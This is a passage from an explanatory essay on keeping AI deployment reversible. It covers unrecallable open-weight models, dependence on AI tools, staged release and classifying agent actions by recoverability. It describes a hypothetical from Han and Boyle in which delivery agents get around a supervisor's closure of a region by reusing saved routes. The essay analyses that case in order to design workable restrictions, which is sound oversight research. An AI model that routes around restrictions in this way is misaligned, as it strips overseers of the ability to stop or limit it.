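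According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer can no longer monitor the use of a downloaded copy, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or discontinue it. The developer can take down the official download page, which may deter casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated people can find copies elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but users don't have to install it.

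Developers can still learn something about misuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests watching for abuse of comparable hosted models and tracking publicly posted modified versions. Either method might reveal that criminals are using a model in a new way, but wouldn't give the developer a way to stop them.

Developers therefore have to take precautions before release. They can, for example, filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite a filter that used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

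An open-weight model can't be recalled if it proves dangerous, but this permanence also benefits users, because no company or government can take a downloaded model away from them overnight. A business that kept a safe open-weight model in reserve would have had a dependable fallback when Fable 5 disappeared.

### Work that people no longer do

An organisation with no workable alternative to a system may find it very hard to stop using it, even if it keeps the legal right and physical means to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people can lose the knowledge and organisational capacity to do the work themselves.

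In a hypothetical example, suppose an insurer's 100 clerks process 10,000 claims a week. The insurer gives most of the work to agents and keeps 20 clerks. If it then has to switch the agents off, the shutdown might take a minute, but the remaining clerks can process only 2,000 claims in the first week, leaving 8,000 waiting. If the insurer can hire and train 10 clerks a week, it will need eight weeks to get back to 100, and by then the backlog will have reached 36,000 claims.

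Good evidence of such dependence is scarce. The Fable 5 outage was a mild test, since customers had used the model for only three days and other Claude models kept working. METR (2026) found a more telling sign by accident. Its earlier study had found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower in early 2025, and in August it began a larger experiment with newer tools. Significantly more developers declined to take part than before because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers also said they were withholding some tasks from the experiment for that reason. METR concluded that its new data gave an unreliable estimate of how much the tools helped.

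These programmers could presumably still write code unaided, so METR's experience is evidence of a strong preference for working with AI rather than of lost skill. GPT-4o's return showed that such a preference can be enough to reverse a withdrawal.

### Agents that find another route

Agents built into a service can defeat a restriction without breaking any rule. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) imagine a delivery company whose agents plan routes, check them, dispatch vehicles and repair communications. A supervisor closes a region by withholding routes to it. Over time, the checking agents save verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. When the supervisor next closes the region, vehicles keep going there on saved routes, although every agent has stayed within its role.

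Han and Boyle count a restriction J as workable only if it meets two conditions:

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Risk is the worst-case probability that the forbidden effect still happens as the agents adapt, and Service is the useful work that continues. The limit ε is the highest acceptable risk, and u is the lowest acceptable service. Han and Boyle leave open who should set these limits. The table uses invented figures, with ε set at 1 percent and u at 90 percent of normal deliveries.

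| Restriction | Risk | Service | Workable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding routes, at first | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withholding routes, after agents have saved some | 40% | 95% | No |
| Shutting everything down | 0% | 0% | No |
| Refusing any dispatch without current authorisation | 0.5% | 92% | Yes |

A total shutdown always meets the risk limit, but it also stops all the company's deliveries, so managers will hesitate to order one. Han and Boyle want developers to test a replacement restriction before the old one stops working, and to recheck it before each update. They propose a research programme and report no experiments, so it is still unknown how often real agents would get around a restriction in this way.

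### Ways to keep withdrawal possible

The authorisation check in Han and Boyle's example is a form of expiring permission. The agents may keep their saved routes, but they cannot act on them unless someone has renewed their authority. If evidence for trusting them stops coming in, their autonomy lapses without anyone having to withdraw it. Renewals take staff time, and a late one can halt a service that was working well. People who renew dozens of permissions a week may also approve them as automatically as Claude Code's users approved commands. The check also offers no protection if agents can dispatch a vehicle without going through it.

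Staged release exposes failures while few people depend on a system. Semafor reported that OpenAI released Astra in phases, starting with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. For open-weight models, partial access is a developer's last chance to decide against full release, and Casper and colleagues want more research on how to arrange it. Staged release also causes delay and can miss rare failures. If 1,000 testers each give an agent 10 tasks a day for 30 days, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that affects one task in 100,000, but only a 26 percent chance of seeing one that affects one in a million.

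Switching an agent off doesn't repair what it has already done. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards. By default, its software leaves the first two classes to the user's existing rules and asks before any action in the other three. The software doesn't make backups itself, so an action may count as recoverable only because the deployer has promised to keep a copy. Restoring that copy can do new damage, such as erasing a colleague's later work on the same file.

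*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. Rehearsals cause fairly little disruption. If the insurer turned its agents off for one day each quarter, its 20 clerks would fall 1,600 claims behind each time, or about 1.2 percent of a year's work in total. Retaining expertise is more expensive. Keeping another 30 trained clerks would reduce the first week's shortfall from 8,000 claims to 5,000, but the insurer would lose more than a third of its salary savings.

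An old model also costs money to host and test, and it may be less safe than its successor, as GPT-4o was. Collingridge recognised this kind of tradeoff. Genus and Stirling explain that he favoured keeping several options open, even if that meant losing economies of scale, and that he saw competition as an obstacle because it can narrow the options. An insurer that pays for spare clerks has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, so competition can weaken the ability to reverse a decision as well as the caution that should have come before it.

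Han and Boyle also propose separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. Someone could order a narrow emergency stop on limited evidence, subject to later review, but restoring the system would require new evidence and independent approval. Aviation regulators already work somewhat like this, but OpenAI did not when it restarted its own training. The drawback is that users may wait a long time for a harmless system to return. Fable 5's customers waited 19 days under an order with no public test for lifting it. Han and Boyle would limit immediate stops to risks specified in advance, so Anthropic would at least have known what it had to fix.
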